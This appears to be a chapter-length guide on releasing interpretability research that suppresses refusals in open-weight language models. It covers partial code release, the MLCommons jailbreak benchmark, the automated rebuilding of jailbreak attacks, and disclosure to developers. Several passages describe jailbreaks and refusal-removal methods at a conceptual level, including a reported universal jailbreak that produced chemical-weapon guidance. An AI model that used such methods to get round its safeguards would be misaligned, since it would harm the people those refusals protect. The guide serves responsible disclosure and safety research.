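Someone who doubts a paper on refusal might rerun the analysis, test the causal claim, or try the method on other models, and each of these checks requires different files.

A reader needs the recorded results and the analysis code to rerun the analysis. The results can be a table showing, for each prompt and model, whether the model refused before and after the intervention. It needn't contain the models' answers. With this table, a reader can recompute every percentage in the paper and see whether a few odd prompts account for most of the effect, but can't check whether the table itself is right. Suppose a bug damaged the model so badly that it produced gibberish, and the team's scoring counted gibberish as an answer. The table would show a large effect, and anyone who reran the analysis would get the same wrong result.

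To test the causal claim, the reader has to intervene on the model again. This requires the intervention code (or a description good enough to rewrite it), the model, the prompts and the rule for deciding what counts as a refusal. Computed data make the test faster and help to locate errors, because readers can compare the data with their own results and see which step differs. Altered weights are a poor substitute because they let readers confirm that the model refuses less, but readers would have to work backwards to find out what the team changed.

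Extending the result requires code that works on models the team never tried. This code may be the most scientifically valuable part of a release, but it also helps people who want to remove refusals from future models, so its scientific value can't be separated from its risk.

The scoring rule is harmless to publish and can determine the measured success rate. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, tested published jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals. In some cases they could not reproduce the original papers' success rates, partly because models and settings differed and partly because the papers defined success differently. Some counted any answer without an explicit refusal, some required a real attempt at the task, and others required an answer that achieved the harmful aim. A team that withholds its code can still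 remove this last source of disagreement by publishing its full scoring rule, with examples of borderline cases.

### Where a partial release still works

*Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026), a review of research methods, treats opening the data, opening the code and registering the analysis plan in advance as separate commitments. Researchers studying a company's private records may be unable to publish their data but can still publish their code and plan. An interpretability team may be able to share its results freely but prefer to withhold its code. Registering a plan adds no risk if the plan names only the models, prompts and scoring rule. Registration also makes it harder for the team to pick a flattering result afterwards, which matters more when nobody else can rerun the experiment.

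*Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026), which tests defences for AI agents that use software tools, divides its release by file and by date. It publishes the test harness, defences, metrics and analysis scripts, but withholds the full attack suites and detailed results until the archival version is public. Until then, other researchers can check that the published code works and try it on their own attacks, but they can't confirm the reported numbers. The release date depends on the publishing schedule, and the attacks will be just as usable after it, so the delay helps only if defenders use the time to prepare.

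*A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (2026) describes another way to divide a release. Its code is to be public, but the text of its 1,554 prompts goes only to researchers who ask for access, and interpretability is among the accepted purposes. All the prompts come from four collections that were already public, so the restriction can't keep any individual prompt secret. It can still protect the sorting, which separates requests for working malicious programs from requests for security knowledge. That benefit seems modest, but the restriction also does little harm to science, because researchers can apply for the prompts.

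The evidence for a causal claim about refusal is harder to divide into parts to publish and parts to withhold. A team could release code for one older model. Other researchers could then test the claim on that model, but they would have to trust the team about the other models. This limits misuse only if the code fails on newer models, and sometimes running it on one only requires changing the model's name in a settings file. The team could instead leave out the function that the claim depends on. Readers could then check the rest of the code but not the claim, and a programmer who understands the paper could probably write the missing function. A demonstration on a harmless behaviour, such as the capital-city example, would show that the tool works but would not test the claim about refusal.

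If a team withholds its code, the best remaining way to check the results is for someone outside the team to run the code and report what happened. The team can also publish a hash of its files, a short string that changes if anyone alters them, so that a reviewer who receives the files later can confirm they are the ones used for the paper. The hash doesn't show that the code is correct, so somebody still has to read it.

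### The MLCommons benchmark

The most complete recent example of a restricted release is the jailbreak benchmark from MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities that runs AI benchmarks. The team gave eight open-weight models 264 harmful requests, first plainly and then rewritten with known jailbreaks, and the share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. The table shows what the team published and what it withheld.

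| Material | Public | Kept for authorised auditors and trusted researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Broad categories and how the team selected them | Which attacks it used, their settings and the code |
| Prompts | How the team chose the original requests | The rewritten prompts, and which attack went with which request |
| Scoring | Stages, rubric, rules and measured error rates | The models that did the scoring, their instructions and thresholds |
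| Results | Overall grades for each model; averages across models by type of harm and type of attack | Detailed results for each model, all responses and human annotations |

The team's criteria for release are the severity of a weakness, whether an attack transfers to other models, whether it scales, whether anyone can patch the weakness, and what might follow from it. Maple and colleagues also ask whether a disclosure only documents a weakness or "materially reduces the effort, expertise, or resources" needed to exploit it. The answer is clear for some interpretability releases. A sentence reporting that refusal in five models depends on certain internal states only documents a weakness, while a script that takes a model's name and returns a model that doesn't refuse saves its user nearly all the work. Computed data are in between, and because Maple and colleagues don't define "materially",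 a team has to settle such cases itself.

Because nobody can recall published results, MLCommons treated every disclosure as irreversible and judged it by the worst realistic harm instead of the typical harm. For each type of harm it considered, among other things, whether the content had any lawful use, how skilled the likely attackers were, and whether they mainly lacked information or materials. The added-harm formula in the previous section uses an average, which can hide a small chance of a catastrophe. But a team that applied worst-case reasoning literally would publish nothing, because almost any model without refusals might help a murderer. The worst case therefore has to be realistic, and asking what attackers lack is a good way to judge that. If someone planning an attack already has the instructions and can't get the materials, another source of instructions makes little difference.

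The consultation also changed some decisions. Maple and colleagues expected to publish only averages across all the models for indiscriminate weapons. They gave child sexual exploitation equally close scrutiny, but child-safety experts told them that results for individual models would help organisations that respond to it, so MLCommons expects to publish those in later versions. It withheld them this time because they weren't accurate enough. Its automated scoring marked 16.4% of unsafe answers as safe and 37.9% of safe answers as unsafe, and a member organisation had proposed publishing such sensitive results only with margins of error. An interpretability team could adopt the same condition for naming models whose refusals are easy to remove, because that is a serious claim to base on a weak measurement.

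The benchmark applies to interpretability only by analogy, because it excludes attacks that alter weights or need access to internal states. Code that suppresses refusal would score worse than a jailbreak prompt on most of its criteria, because the code can affect every request instead of one and the developer can't patch existing copies of the model. But the criteria don't cover what people can already do, so a team also needs the comparison with existing tools.

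MLCommons also kept material secret to stop developers from gaming its benchmark, a concern that interpretability teams mostly don't have. If developers could see the test prompts, they could train their models to refuse those prompts without making the models any safer, and if they could see the scoring system, they could tune their models to score well. This explains much of what MLCommons withheld, especially the details of the scoring. A paper explaining how refusal works doesn't rank competing products, so a team can't cite the benchmark as a precedent for withholding everything.

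The secrecy made the results harder for outsiders to check, even with careful reporting. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. Maple and colleagues suggest that the models may have misunderstood the rewritten requests, that the scoring may have misread disguised answers, or that the models recognised the attacks, but they can't tell which from their results. Outside researchers might find out if they had the responses. After the tests, the team also discovered that it had used one of the eight models to generate prompts for one of the attacks, which may have made that model look weaker. It disclosed the overlap and calculated that it wouldn't change the model's grade. Readers couldn't have found the overlap themselves, because they don't know which attacks MLCommons used.

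In principle, auditors can examine the retained evidence, which would address this objection. So far, the only outside check Maple and colleagues describe is a member organisation's review of the attack code. That is better than no check, but a member is not fully independent, and MLCommons decides who counts as authorised.

### The case for runnable code

In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue that safety tests go out of date because someone has to rebuild each new attack by hand, often weeks or months after its publication. A model may then score well only because the test lacks recent attacks. They built a system of AI coding agents that turns papers about jailbreak prompts into working programs and runs them all under the same conditions. It reproduced 30 attacks in an average of 28 minutes each. Their success rates were on average 0.26 percentage points above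 the published ones, but the typical gap was 5.7 points, because some rates were too high and others too low.

This is a strong argument for publishing code that runs, since a developer can't easily defend against an attack it can't reproduce. But the experiment also suggests that withholding code may achieve little. Eight of the 30 attacks had no usable published code, and the agents rebuilt them from the papers alone. The success rates of those eight were on average about 4.5 points below the published ones, which is close enough for most beneficial or harmful purposes.

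Fang and colleagues also rebuilt five attacks twice, once from the paper alone and once with the original code to consult. The average success rate was 66.5% from the paper alone and 86.3% with the code. The gain ranged from about 5 percentage points for simple methods to 49 for a complicated one, mostly because the code showed small implementation choices that the papers had left out. Fang and colleagues chose several of the five attacks for their large gains in the main experiment, so the sample isn't random, but the pattern is plausible. Withholding code does more to prevent misuse of a complicated method than of a simple one, but it also makes the complicated method harder for honest researchers to verify. The simple intervention that Arditi and colleagues described in 2024 would presumably be among the easier methods to rebuild without code.

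The system doesn't yet cover attacks that need a model's internals, so these percentages shouldn't be applied to interpretability code. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that their work is dual-use and may make misuse easier, but they still published their code.

In *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild*, Lent, Galinkin and colleagues (2025) start from the customs of computer security. They examined 80 peer-reviewed papers from 2019 to 2024 on attacks and defences for language models, and judged 36% to be functionally closed-source, including papers whose links were broken or led to empty repositories. They argue that missing code handicaps defenders, because attackers will always find time to rebuild an attack, whereas defenders also have systems to run and alerts to answer. They add that security researchers have largely rejected "security through obscurity", meaning reliance on secrecy for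 protection, because secrets are hard to keep and create false confidence.

The 36% measures how often code was missing, and Lent and colleagues didn't test whether its absence harmed any defenders. It also doesn't show that researchers withheld code for safety reasons. About half of the papers didn't discuss ethics at all, so in many cases nobody may have decided whether to release the code. Most of the models in the sample were also older and smaller than those people now use as chatbots.

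The argument that attackers will always rebuild the code applies much better to skilled, determined people than to hobbyists or petty criminals. The growth in altered models after Heretic appeared suggests that many people act only when a tool makes it easy. The objection to security through obscurity also doesn't quite apply here, because it concerns people who leave a flaw unrepaired and hope nobody notices. A team that publishes its finding but withholds a convenient tool isn't hiding the flaw, although it would be wrong to claim that the models are safe as a result.

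The disagreement therefore depends largely on who would use the code and how long they would take without it. If a coding agent can rebuild a method from the paper in half an hour, withholding the code slows both attackers and defenders less. A team that thinks its method is dangerous would have to leave details out of the paper too, as MLCommons did, and then readers can't properly assess the science.

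Lent and colleagues recommend releasing demonstration code where appropriate and otherwise explaining in the paper why not. They also say that a team that won't release its code should ask whether it ought to publish the finding at all. This is a good test of consistency. If a competent reader could rebuild the code from the paper in an afternoon, the team needs a reason to think that withholding it would still make a difference, as it may with unskilled users.

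### Who decides

In most research groups the authors decide what to release, often in the last week before a deadline. They know the work best, but they also want credit, and a reproducible paper usually earns more of it. When several people hold copies of the files, any of them can upload everything, so the least cautious member decides for the whole group unless it has agreed on a rule.

Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, propose review boards for companies that build advanced AI. Each board would include at least one person from the company's technical safety, governance and security teams. Members would read each paper's abstract, exempt most papers immediately, and recommend publishing, withholding or changing the rest. Each company would decide whether the recommendations are binding. Wasil and colleagues expected about three to ten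 full reviews at the rate companies were then publishing, and suggested a limit of perhaps two weeks for each. They admit that a board may slow research and that members may fear retaliation if they oppose a release their managers want.

Their proposal concerns catastrophic risks from new AI capabilities, and a university group has no safety or governance team. It may have a research ethics committee. Aalborg University's committee approved the audit by Lent and colleagues, which analysed data about papers' authors. But a committee used to questions about personal data may have nobody who can judge intervention code. A small group might do better to ask a colleague in computer security and an interpretability researcher from another university, neither of whom gains from the paper. A junior researcher isn't a good choice to review a professor's release, because the fear of retaliation applies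 here too.

Wasil and colleagues also suggest that researchers complete a questionnaire before a major release, covering possible misuse, expected benefits and alternatives to full disclosure. They cite evidence that checklists reduce errors in surgery, where even ordinary items can prevent someone from forgetting a step. They warn that a questionnaire can give false reassurance if researchers treat it as a formality or use it to justify a decision they have already made. For interpretability code, the useful questions are what someone could do with each file that they couldn't do with the paper, and which claim nobody could check without that file. If the answer to the second question is vague, that is a good reason to leave the file out.

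It helps to ask early what to publish and what to withhold, as Wasil and colleagues recommend. If anyone had raised the question at the start, the student in the hypothetical group could have written a script to apply the change temporarily during each experiment, leaving no altered models to worry about.

Researchers may resist a delay because another group could publish first. Wasil and colleagues propose that a team record its work in a private, time-stamped repository, with a short explanation for withholding it. The team would publish when someone else reports a similar finding, or after a set period. The precedent is Robert Hooke, who published his law of springs as an anagram so that he could prove his priority without revealing the law. The method protects a team's claim to credit, but it may not help a doctoral student much if they need a readable publication this year. Withholding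 part of the code in this way is easier to accept than withholding the whole paper.

### The invented group's decisions

Suppose the group gives two outside colleagues two of the remaining six weeks to review the folder. They start from the earlier estimate of many altered copies of the four older models and none of the fifth. The group also prepares a results table, which it had not planned to publish. The decisions might look like this.

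| Artifact | What others can check with it | What it would add | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper, with the scoring rule | The reasoning and the method | Evidence of the weakness; details of the fifth model's design would also help others write a tool for it | Publish without those details |
| Results table and analysis code | Every published figure | Almost nothing | Publish for all five models |
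| Intervention code | The causal claim, and whether it extends to other models | Little for the older models; the first working tool for the fifth | Publish for the older four |
| Computed data | Whether a reader's own calculation agrees | Saves the slowest step | Publish for one older model |
| Prompts from earlier collections | The refusal rates | Nothing new | Name the collections and list the items used |
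| Prompts the group wrote | The remaining refusal rates | Depends on how much specialist detail they contain | Publish the ordinary ones |
| Altered weights | Hardly anything beyond what the code allows | Ready-made models that nobody can recall | Delete |

The decision about the code depends on whether the version for the older models also works on the fifth, perhaps after a trivial change. The group should test this before opening the repository, because curious readers will. If it does work, publishing it releases a tool for the fifth model, however the folder is labelled. The group would then have to withhold the general version and publish something narrower, or accept the risk and say so.

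Computed data for one older model are enough for readers to check whether their own calculation works. Publishing data for the other three would add little risk, but readers don't need them. The results table can still list every one of the group's own prompts by number, so that readers can see how the withheld ones affect the averages.

Withholding the material on the fifth model weakens the paper. Readers can repeat the experiment on four models, but for the fifth they have only the results table and the group's word. One of the outside reviewers could run the withheld code and confirm the result in a signed note. This would help more with honest mistakes in the code than with mistakes in the approach. The group could also limit its main claim to four models and describe the fifth as a preliminary result. A journal referee may reasonably find this unsatisfying, because the fifth model is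 the newest and probably the one readers care about most.

The files that the group publishes also need an ordinary security check. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* describes a study in which Rani and Rossow examined 509 artifacts from leading security conferences and found insecure code in many of them. After removing false alarms, they judged that 41.6% of the common problems could matter in practical use. The review recommends specifying exact versions of any outside software, documenting what the code sends over the network, and removing passwords, keys and permissive default settings. Research code that downloads restricted models may well contain somebody's personal access key.

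The group also needs to decide when to reconsider releasing the withheld code. It could set a date six months away and agree to revisit the decision sooner if other people publish working tools for the fifth model, since its own code would then add much less to what is already public. The student may have graduated by then, so the supervisor should keep the files and be the contact for researchers who want to verify the result.

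## Notifying the developers of affected models

The hypothetical group has decided what to publish, but the developers of the five affected models don't yet know about the paper. Under coordinated disclosure, the group would warn them privately before publishing. That practice assumes developers can fix their products, but they can't fix copies of a model that people have already downloaded. A team therefore has to work out what a notice could still achieve before deciding whom to notify and how long to wait.

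### How disclosure works for software

A researcher who finds a flaw in a program checks that it is real, then sends the developer a private report with enough detail to reproduce it. The developer acknowledges the report, reproduces the flaw and judges how serious it is. They agree on a period of silence, or embargo, while the developer writes and distributes a fix. The researcher then publishes, so that users know why they should update and other programmers can avoid the same mistake.

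The embargo needs an end date, because otherwise a developer could keep the researcher quiet by never fixing the flaw. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) say in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that embargoes traditionally last a few months. When one flaw affects many companies' products, a coordinator can help. The best known is the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which since 1988 has received reports, arranged fixes with the companies and published advisories afterwards.

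Even for software, reporting a flaw often doesn't lead quickly to a fix. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses Claude to find flaws in other people's open-source programs. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company validates each finding, then notifies the program's maintainers privately and gives them time to issue a fix before details become public. By 2 November 2026, it had disclosed 5,087 flaws in 680 projects and knew of patches for 629 of the flaws, or about 12% (Anthropic, 2026). Some of the reports were probably recent, and maintainers may have fixed other flaws without saying so.

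### Which steps fail for models

A company that hosts a model can change it for every user at once by retraining it or adding a filter. The later steps of the procedure are much less useful when users have downloaded the weights, because the company cannot change those copies.

| Step | Ordinary software | Hosted model | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private report | Usually straightforward | Many channels exclude jailbreaks | The same, often with several developers to tell |
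| Acknowledgement | The developer reproduces the flaw | Harder, because answers can vary between attempts | Easier, because both sides have the same weights |
| Agreed delay | Time to write a fix | Time to retrain or add a filter | Time to prepare |
| Fix | An update that users install | One change reaches everybody | Later versions only |
| Publication | Tells users to update | Describes a weakness that the company may have removed | Describes a weakness that existing copies still have |

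A notice about an open-weight model can still be useful. The developer can correct the model's documentation and test its next model for the same weakness before releasing it. Companies that build products on an open-weight model inherit its flaws, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out, and a clear warning might persuade them to add filters of their own. The developer and the platforms that host models can also watch for altered copies.

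The developer may also find a mistake in the research. It knows how people should run the model, and a team that formats its prompts wrongly might measure a weakness that ordinary users would never encounter. The chance of catching such an error would justify sending a notice even if the developer could do nothing about the finding.

### Complaints about the reporting channels

In August 2026, Rich Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave complained that most companies offer no official way to report a jailbreak. Barton-Cooper manages research at MATS, an AI safety organisation, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers and governments. OpenAI and Anthropic do have official channels, but their bounty programmes, which pay researchers for finding flaws, generally require a non-disclosure agreement that can prevent a researcher from ever discussing the finding elsewhere. Companies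 also grade the severity of reports themselves, often by private criteria, and a low grade makes their safeguards look better.

Some of the evidence comes from Barton-Cooper and Gleave's own attempts to report problems. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, about a universal jailbreak, one that works on a wide range of harmful requests. He included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. He and Gleave also tried the feedback buttons in Google's product, which let them mark an answer as unsafe but not describe the method that produced it.

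A survey of AI companies' disclosure policies supports part of the complaint, although one unanswered email doesn't show how often companies ignore reports. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the policies of 264 companies and found that 36% had no reporting channel, compared with 8% of those that provide models. Only 11 policies mentioned jailbreaking, and eight of those excluded it. A researcher with a jailbreak to report is therefore more likely to find a channel that won't accept it than to find no channel.

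Piao and colleagues found several reasons in companies' policies for excluding jailbreaks. Google's were that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing jailbreaks completely may be infeasible. The first makes sense for ordinary security flaws, where the victim is usually someone other than the user, but it is a poor reason if the danger is what the user will do with the answer. The second is more serious. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defences can use a few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks, but this helps only where a company controls the running model.

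The companies' own terms confirm much of the criticism. OpenAI opened a bounty for safety flaws in March (OpenAI, 2026) and made a separate bounty for biological risks permanent in July (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic has a bounty for jailbreaks of its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters around its models, and added a channel for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5. The table includes some conditions that Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote or describe.

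| Programme | What it accepts | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI safety bounty | Hijacked agents, leaks of company information and account abuse, but not jailbreaks | Considers other flaws case by case if they lead directly to harm and have a definite remedy |
| OpenAI biology bounty | Universal jailbreaks that defeat a set biosafety test | Application and NDA; $50,000 for full success |
| Anthropic classifier bounty | Jailbreaks of the filters | Application; private grading criteria; no disclosure without consent |
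| Anthropic cyber channel | Cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Open to anyone without an NDA; unpaid; publication after agreeing on timing |

Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask for programmes that run all year, and OpenAI had partly met that request before their article appeared. Its earlier biology bounty, described in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), took applications for only two months. Barton-Cooper and Gleave overstate their case when they claim that a researcher outside the bounties has nowhere to report a jailbreak for chemical or biological weapons. In May 2025 Anthropic (2025) was accepting reports of universal jailbreaks on biological threats alongside its invitation-only bounty. HackerOne's *Anthropic Expands Their Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2024) gives an email address for any concern about model safety. Emails to a developer may still go unanswered, as Barton-Cooper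 found with SpaceXAI.

Their complaint about NDAs is stronger. When Anthropic reports flaws in other people's software, it publishes the details after a disclosure period, but participants in its classifier bounty need its consent to discuss even jailbreaks it has fixed. Anthropic could argue that instructions for a biological weapon remain dangerous after it fixes the model. That would justify keeping the outputs secret permanently, but it doesn't explain why a researcher can't describe the weakness in general terms.

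Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits also discourages companies from acknowledging reports, because a written record could later help someone prove negligence. They cite a legal argument from 2024 and OpenAI's support, later withdrawn, for a bill limiting liability. This evidence shows that companies worry about liability, but not that the worry caused any particular company to leave a report unacknowledged, since an overworked safety team would do the same.

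The larger problem for interpretability researchers is that these programmes cover hosted products. None of the four lists weaknesses in downloaded weights as in scope. The companies Barton-Cooper and Gleave discuss are also all American, whereas Chinese developers have become major providers of open-weight models. A team using other companies' models will have to look up each developer's policy.

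### Proposed remedies

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want NDAs to cover harmful outputs and full prompts, but to let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable delay. The NDAs would also make exceptions for telling governments and other affected developers. The two also want public criteria for grading reports, independent appeals, and regular sharing of jailbreak data between companies. In the longer term, they propose an independent clearinghouse that would grade each report, notify every affected company at once, and publish figures on how long fixes take.

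A clearinghouse would solve the problem of competing companies not sharing reports with each other. But it would also hold many bypasses that companies had not yet fixed, which would make it an attractive target for thieves. Open-weight models increase this risk, because a bypass for one of them works indefinitely. The clearinghouse could reduce the risk by keeping only a summary of such findings after notifying the developers.

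According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on shared criteria for grading jailbreaks, at least for cybersecurity. The work came after the US government shut down access to Fable 5 within days of its launch, reportedly over a jailbreak. Anthropic's draft scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to find.

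If a jailbreak adds nothing to what existing tools can do, it gets the lowest rating whatever its other scores. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that makes a model find Log4Shell, a software flaw. In December 2021, when no tool could find the flaw, the jailbreak would have been serious. Today it would score zero, since every scanner detects Log4Shell. For the same reason, code that disables refusals would score low for a model that already has many altered copies.

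Under the draft, a technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential scores zero for how easily an attacker can find it, and a public one gets the full score, so publishing a jailbreak can raise its rating. Graders may also raise the final rating if no fix is likely soon. That will nearly always be true of open-weight models, so this adjustment doesn't help distinguish one finding about them from another.

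### One report for many developers

A finding about refusal in general may concern a dozen developers, each with its own reporting form. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that they collected very different information. The form for MITRE ATLAS, a database of attacks on AI systems, had 53 fields, while one of OpenAI's had seven. The paper also found little evidence that developers shared reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models might have the same weakness.

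In response, the researchers consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations and built a free tool, also called FLARE-AI. A reporter answers three yes-or-no questions, which determine the rest of the form, and must complete only six fields. The tool then produces a machine-readable report and suggests recipients. The reporter chooses the recipients, or downloads the report and sends it independently. By default the tool doesn't store reports, which avoids the clearinghouse's problem of holding a valuable collection.

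*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026), the July announcement of FLARE-AI, explains that at launch the tool could deliver reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. Anthropic and Google had advised on the design, but that doesn't commit them to reading the reports. For now, the tool is most useful for preparing one consistent report, which a team should also send to each developer directly.

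### Protection for good-faith testing

Researchers may hesitate to report a jailbreak if finding it broke the company's rules. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) describes researchers who lost their accounts without warning during legitimate work, and others who shared sensitive findings only with close contacts or chose safer topics. It proposes that companies offer a legal safe harbour, which would protect researchers from legal action if they followed the company's disclosure rules, and a technical safe harbour, which would protect their accounts from suspension. To stop criminals from claiming the same protection, companies could let universities or non-profits decide which accounts qualify, or offer a transparent appeal after a suspension.

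Piao and colleagues found safe-harbour clauses, which promise not to sue researchers, in 67% of the 48 policies that mentioned AI flaws and 18% of the 120 that didn't. That is roughly 54 companies, or a fifth of the 264 in the study. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that a clause may not protect someone testing for jailbreaks if the same policy excludes jailbreaks. The clause also doesn't prevent a company from closing a researcher's account.

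The protection developers offer researchers can be partial, as Anthropic's case shows. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) welcomes good-faith reports about its systems, and the terms of its public security bounty support researchers' right to publish. On HackerOne, a platform that runs such programmes, the record for Anthropic's earlier disclosure programme marks the general safe harbour as active but leaves the field for an AI safe harbour empty. The empty field gives researchers no assurance that they are protected when testing a model's refusals, though it doesn't show that Anthropic denied them protection, and that programme has closed.

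Interpretability teams need protection from account suspension less than most researchers because they run downloaded weights on their own computers, though the model's licence may still impose conditions. MLCommons tested only open-weight models in its jailbreak benchmark partly because the terms of hosted models might have forbidden such tests. A team that also wants to test its finding on a developer's hosted models could have its account suspended, so it should ask permission first.

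### How long to wait when no fix is possible

MLCommons gave developers 14 days' notice before publishing. Maple and colleagues report that a developer could decline publication only if its licence or terms prohibited benchmarking. No developer declined. Two weeks is enough to look for errors and prepare a response, but probably not to retrain a model. MLCommons kept its attacks secret, though, so developers had less to prepare for than if a team were about to release working code.

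A longer delay is easiest to justify when the developer can use the time to reduce the risk. For example, it may be about to release a new model with the same design, or it may host a version that it can protect with a filter. If it has no such plans, waiting longer only prolongs the period in which companies and regulators rely on refusals that don't work as they expect, while people who already know about the weakness can keep exploiting it.

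About 30 days between notifying the developer and publishing seems a reasonable default for a finding about open weights. The team should set the publication date in its first message and extend it only if the developer names a specific step it needs to take and says when that step will be finished. The paper and the code can have different release dates. For example, a developer that needs three months to test its next model may object only to the code, in which case the team can publish the paper and release the code later.

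A team should be careful about signing an NDA to get a developer's attention. The NDA in OpenAI's bounty terms covers the prompts, the findings and all communications. A team that submitted a general result about refusal through such a programme might then need the company's permission to publish its own paper or to tell another developer about the same weakness. The team should settle both points in writing with the company before it sends anything.

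### Whom to tell and what to write

The team should notify the developers of all the models it tested on the same day, because a statement by one developer could reveal the weakness in the others' models. Zhu and colleagues estimate that filling in forms for a dozen organisations could take a day or more. This is inconvenient, but after months of research it is hardly a reason not to notify them. If some of the models are modified versions of another company's model, the team should also notify that company, because other users of the original model may have the same problem.

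When a method probably works on dozens of models that the team hasn't tested, telling every developer is less practical, and each extra recipient makes a leak more likely. The team could send a short warning without code to the developers of the newest and most capable models, and ask a coordinator such as CERT to reach the rest.

A report should identify the exact model and version. For hosted models, the developers whom Longpre and colleagues consulted also wanted to know how the researcher had accessed the model and from which country, because the same model may run in several products under different laws. For open weights, the report should include which file the team downloaded, whether it was a compressed copy, and what settings the team used to run it. It should also explain which safeguard fails and under what conditions, how often the model refused before and after the intervention,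 and how the team decided what counted as a refusal.

Recipients also want to know whether a finding is already public or soon will be, but almost none of the forms in the FLARE-AI survey include this question. The team should therefore volunteer its publication date, list the files it intends to release, and name the other developers it has told. It should also make a request that the recipient can act on, such as "Please test your next model for this before release", which is more useful than a general warning about safety.

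The developer needs enough detail to reproduce the result but rarely needs the harmful answers. Sexual images of children must never go into a report, because possessing or sending them may be illegal even as evidence of a flaw. Few reporting systems have instructions for handling such material. FLARE-AI has a question about it at the start and directs the reporter to the proper authorities instead of accepting it.

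### The invented group's notices

Suppose four developers made the group's five models, and one of them made two of the older ones. The group notifies the developers as soon as the outside reviewers finish, 28 days before publication. Each developer receives the draft paper, along with the code and results for its own models. Only the developer of the fifth model receives the code that the group is withholding from the public.

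One developer has no reporting channel, and another has a security form that excludes jailbreaks. The group submits the form anyway and writes to the researchers named on each model's technical report. A week later, it has received an automated reply, an acknowledgement and a correction. The group had left out a standard instruction when running one of the older models, which made the model refuse less often than it should have before the intervention. The group reruns the experiment and finds a slightly larger effect.

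The developer of the fifth model replies last and asks for a three-month delay. When the group asks why, the developer explains that a successor with the same design is due in seven weeks. It wants to test whether the same intervention works on the successor and retrain it if so. It also offers to share early results if the group signs an NDA.

The group declines the NDA because it would cover the paper. It publishes on the original date, since the public version already leaves out the details of the fifth model's design. It also promises to keep the withheld code private for at least the three months, which changes little for the group because it had planned to review that decision only after six months. The fourth developer never answers, even after one reminder. The group keeps a dated copy of both messages and goes ahead.

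## Writing the disclaimer and the ethics statement

While the invented group waits for the developers to reply, it has to write the text that will accompany its files. The student suggests "for educational and research purposes only", a line found in many code repositories. A disclaimer like this, the ethics statement in a paper and the warning on a model's download page have different readers and effects, though people often confuse them.

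### Who reads each text

A repository notice usually goes in the README, the first file people see when they come to use the code. In the notice, the team can explain what the code does and why they wrote it, and give an address for complaints. The notice can't prevent misuse, because the code runs whether or not the user has read the notice, and someone who copies a single code file leaves the README behind.

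A notice doesn't remove liability by itself. Someone who downloads the code without reading the README hasn't agreed to anything, and neither has anyone they harm with it. Binding conditions belong in the licence. Courts in different countries may give different weight to a team's stated intentions, so a university team should ask its lawyers. A detailed warning might help to show that the team foresaw the misuse, but the paper will probably show that anyway. The warning should still be specific, because honest users need to know what they are running.

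The ethics statement is part of the paper, and its main readers are reviewers and other researchers. In it, the team explains who the work could harm, what it did to reduce that harm, and why it went ahead. Reviewers can object before the conference accepts the paper, so the statement, unlike a disclaimer, can affect whether the paper is accepted. But people who find the code through a search engine may never open the paper.

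A warning on a model's page is for people who download the weights. It helps most when someone might otherwise build a product on an altered model without knowing that it rarely refuses. The warning can easily get lost, because whoever uploads a copy writes its page, and 10a Labs counted more than twice as many compressed copies as original altered models. A warning can also attract people looking for such a model. The invented group doesn't need one because it deleted its altered weights.

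### What GitHub recommends

In *Active Malware or Exploits*, GitHub recommends, but does not require, two steps for people who post potentially harmful security research. They should identify and describe the harmful content in a disclaimer, either in the README or in code comments. They should also name a contact for abuse complaints in a SECURITY.md file, so that outsiders can raise a problem with them before reporting it to GitHub. GitHub wrote this advice for malware and exploits, so it applies only by analogy to code that suppresses refusals.

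The student's line doesn't follow this advice, because it mentions only the purpose that users are supposed to have. A visitor couldn't tell from it whether the repository draws graphs or disables safeguards. A better notice might read:

> This repository contains code that suppresses refusals in the four open-weight language models listed below. We wrote it to test whether certain internal states are necessary for refusal. While the code is running, the models will answer many requests they normally refuse, including dangerous ones. Do not connect it to anything other people can use. Our paper explains what we have withheld and why. To report misuse or a safety problem, write to the address in SECURITY.md. Please do not post harmful answers in public issues.

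GitHub's sample text for SECURITY.md asks people to open an issue, which anyone can read if the repository is public. The group should instead give a private email address, either the supervisor's or a shared one, because someone reporting misuse may want to include the harmful answer. A short comment above the function that suppresses refusal would also help, because programmers often copy a function without the rest of the repository.

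### What security conferences ask for

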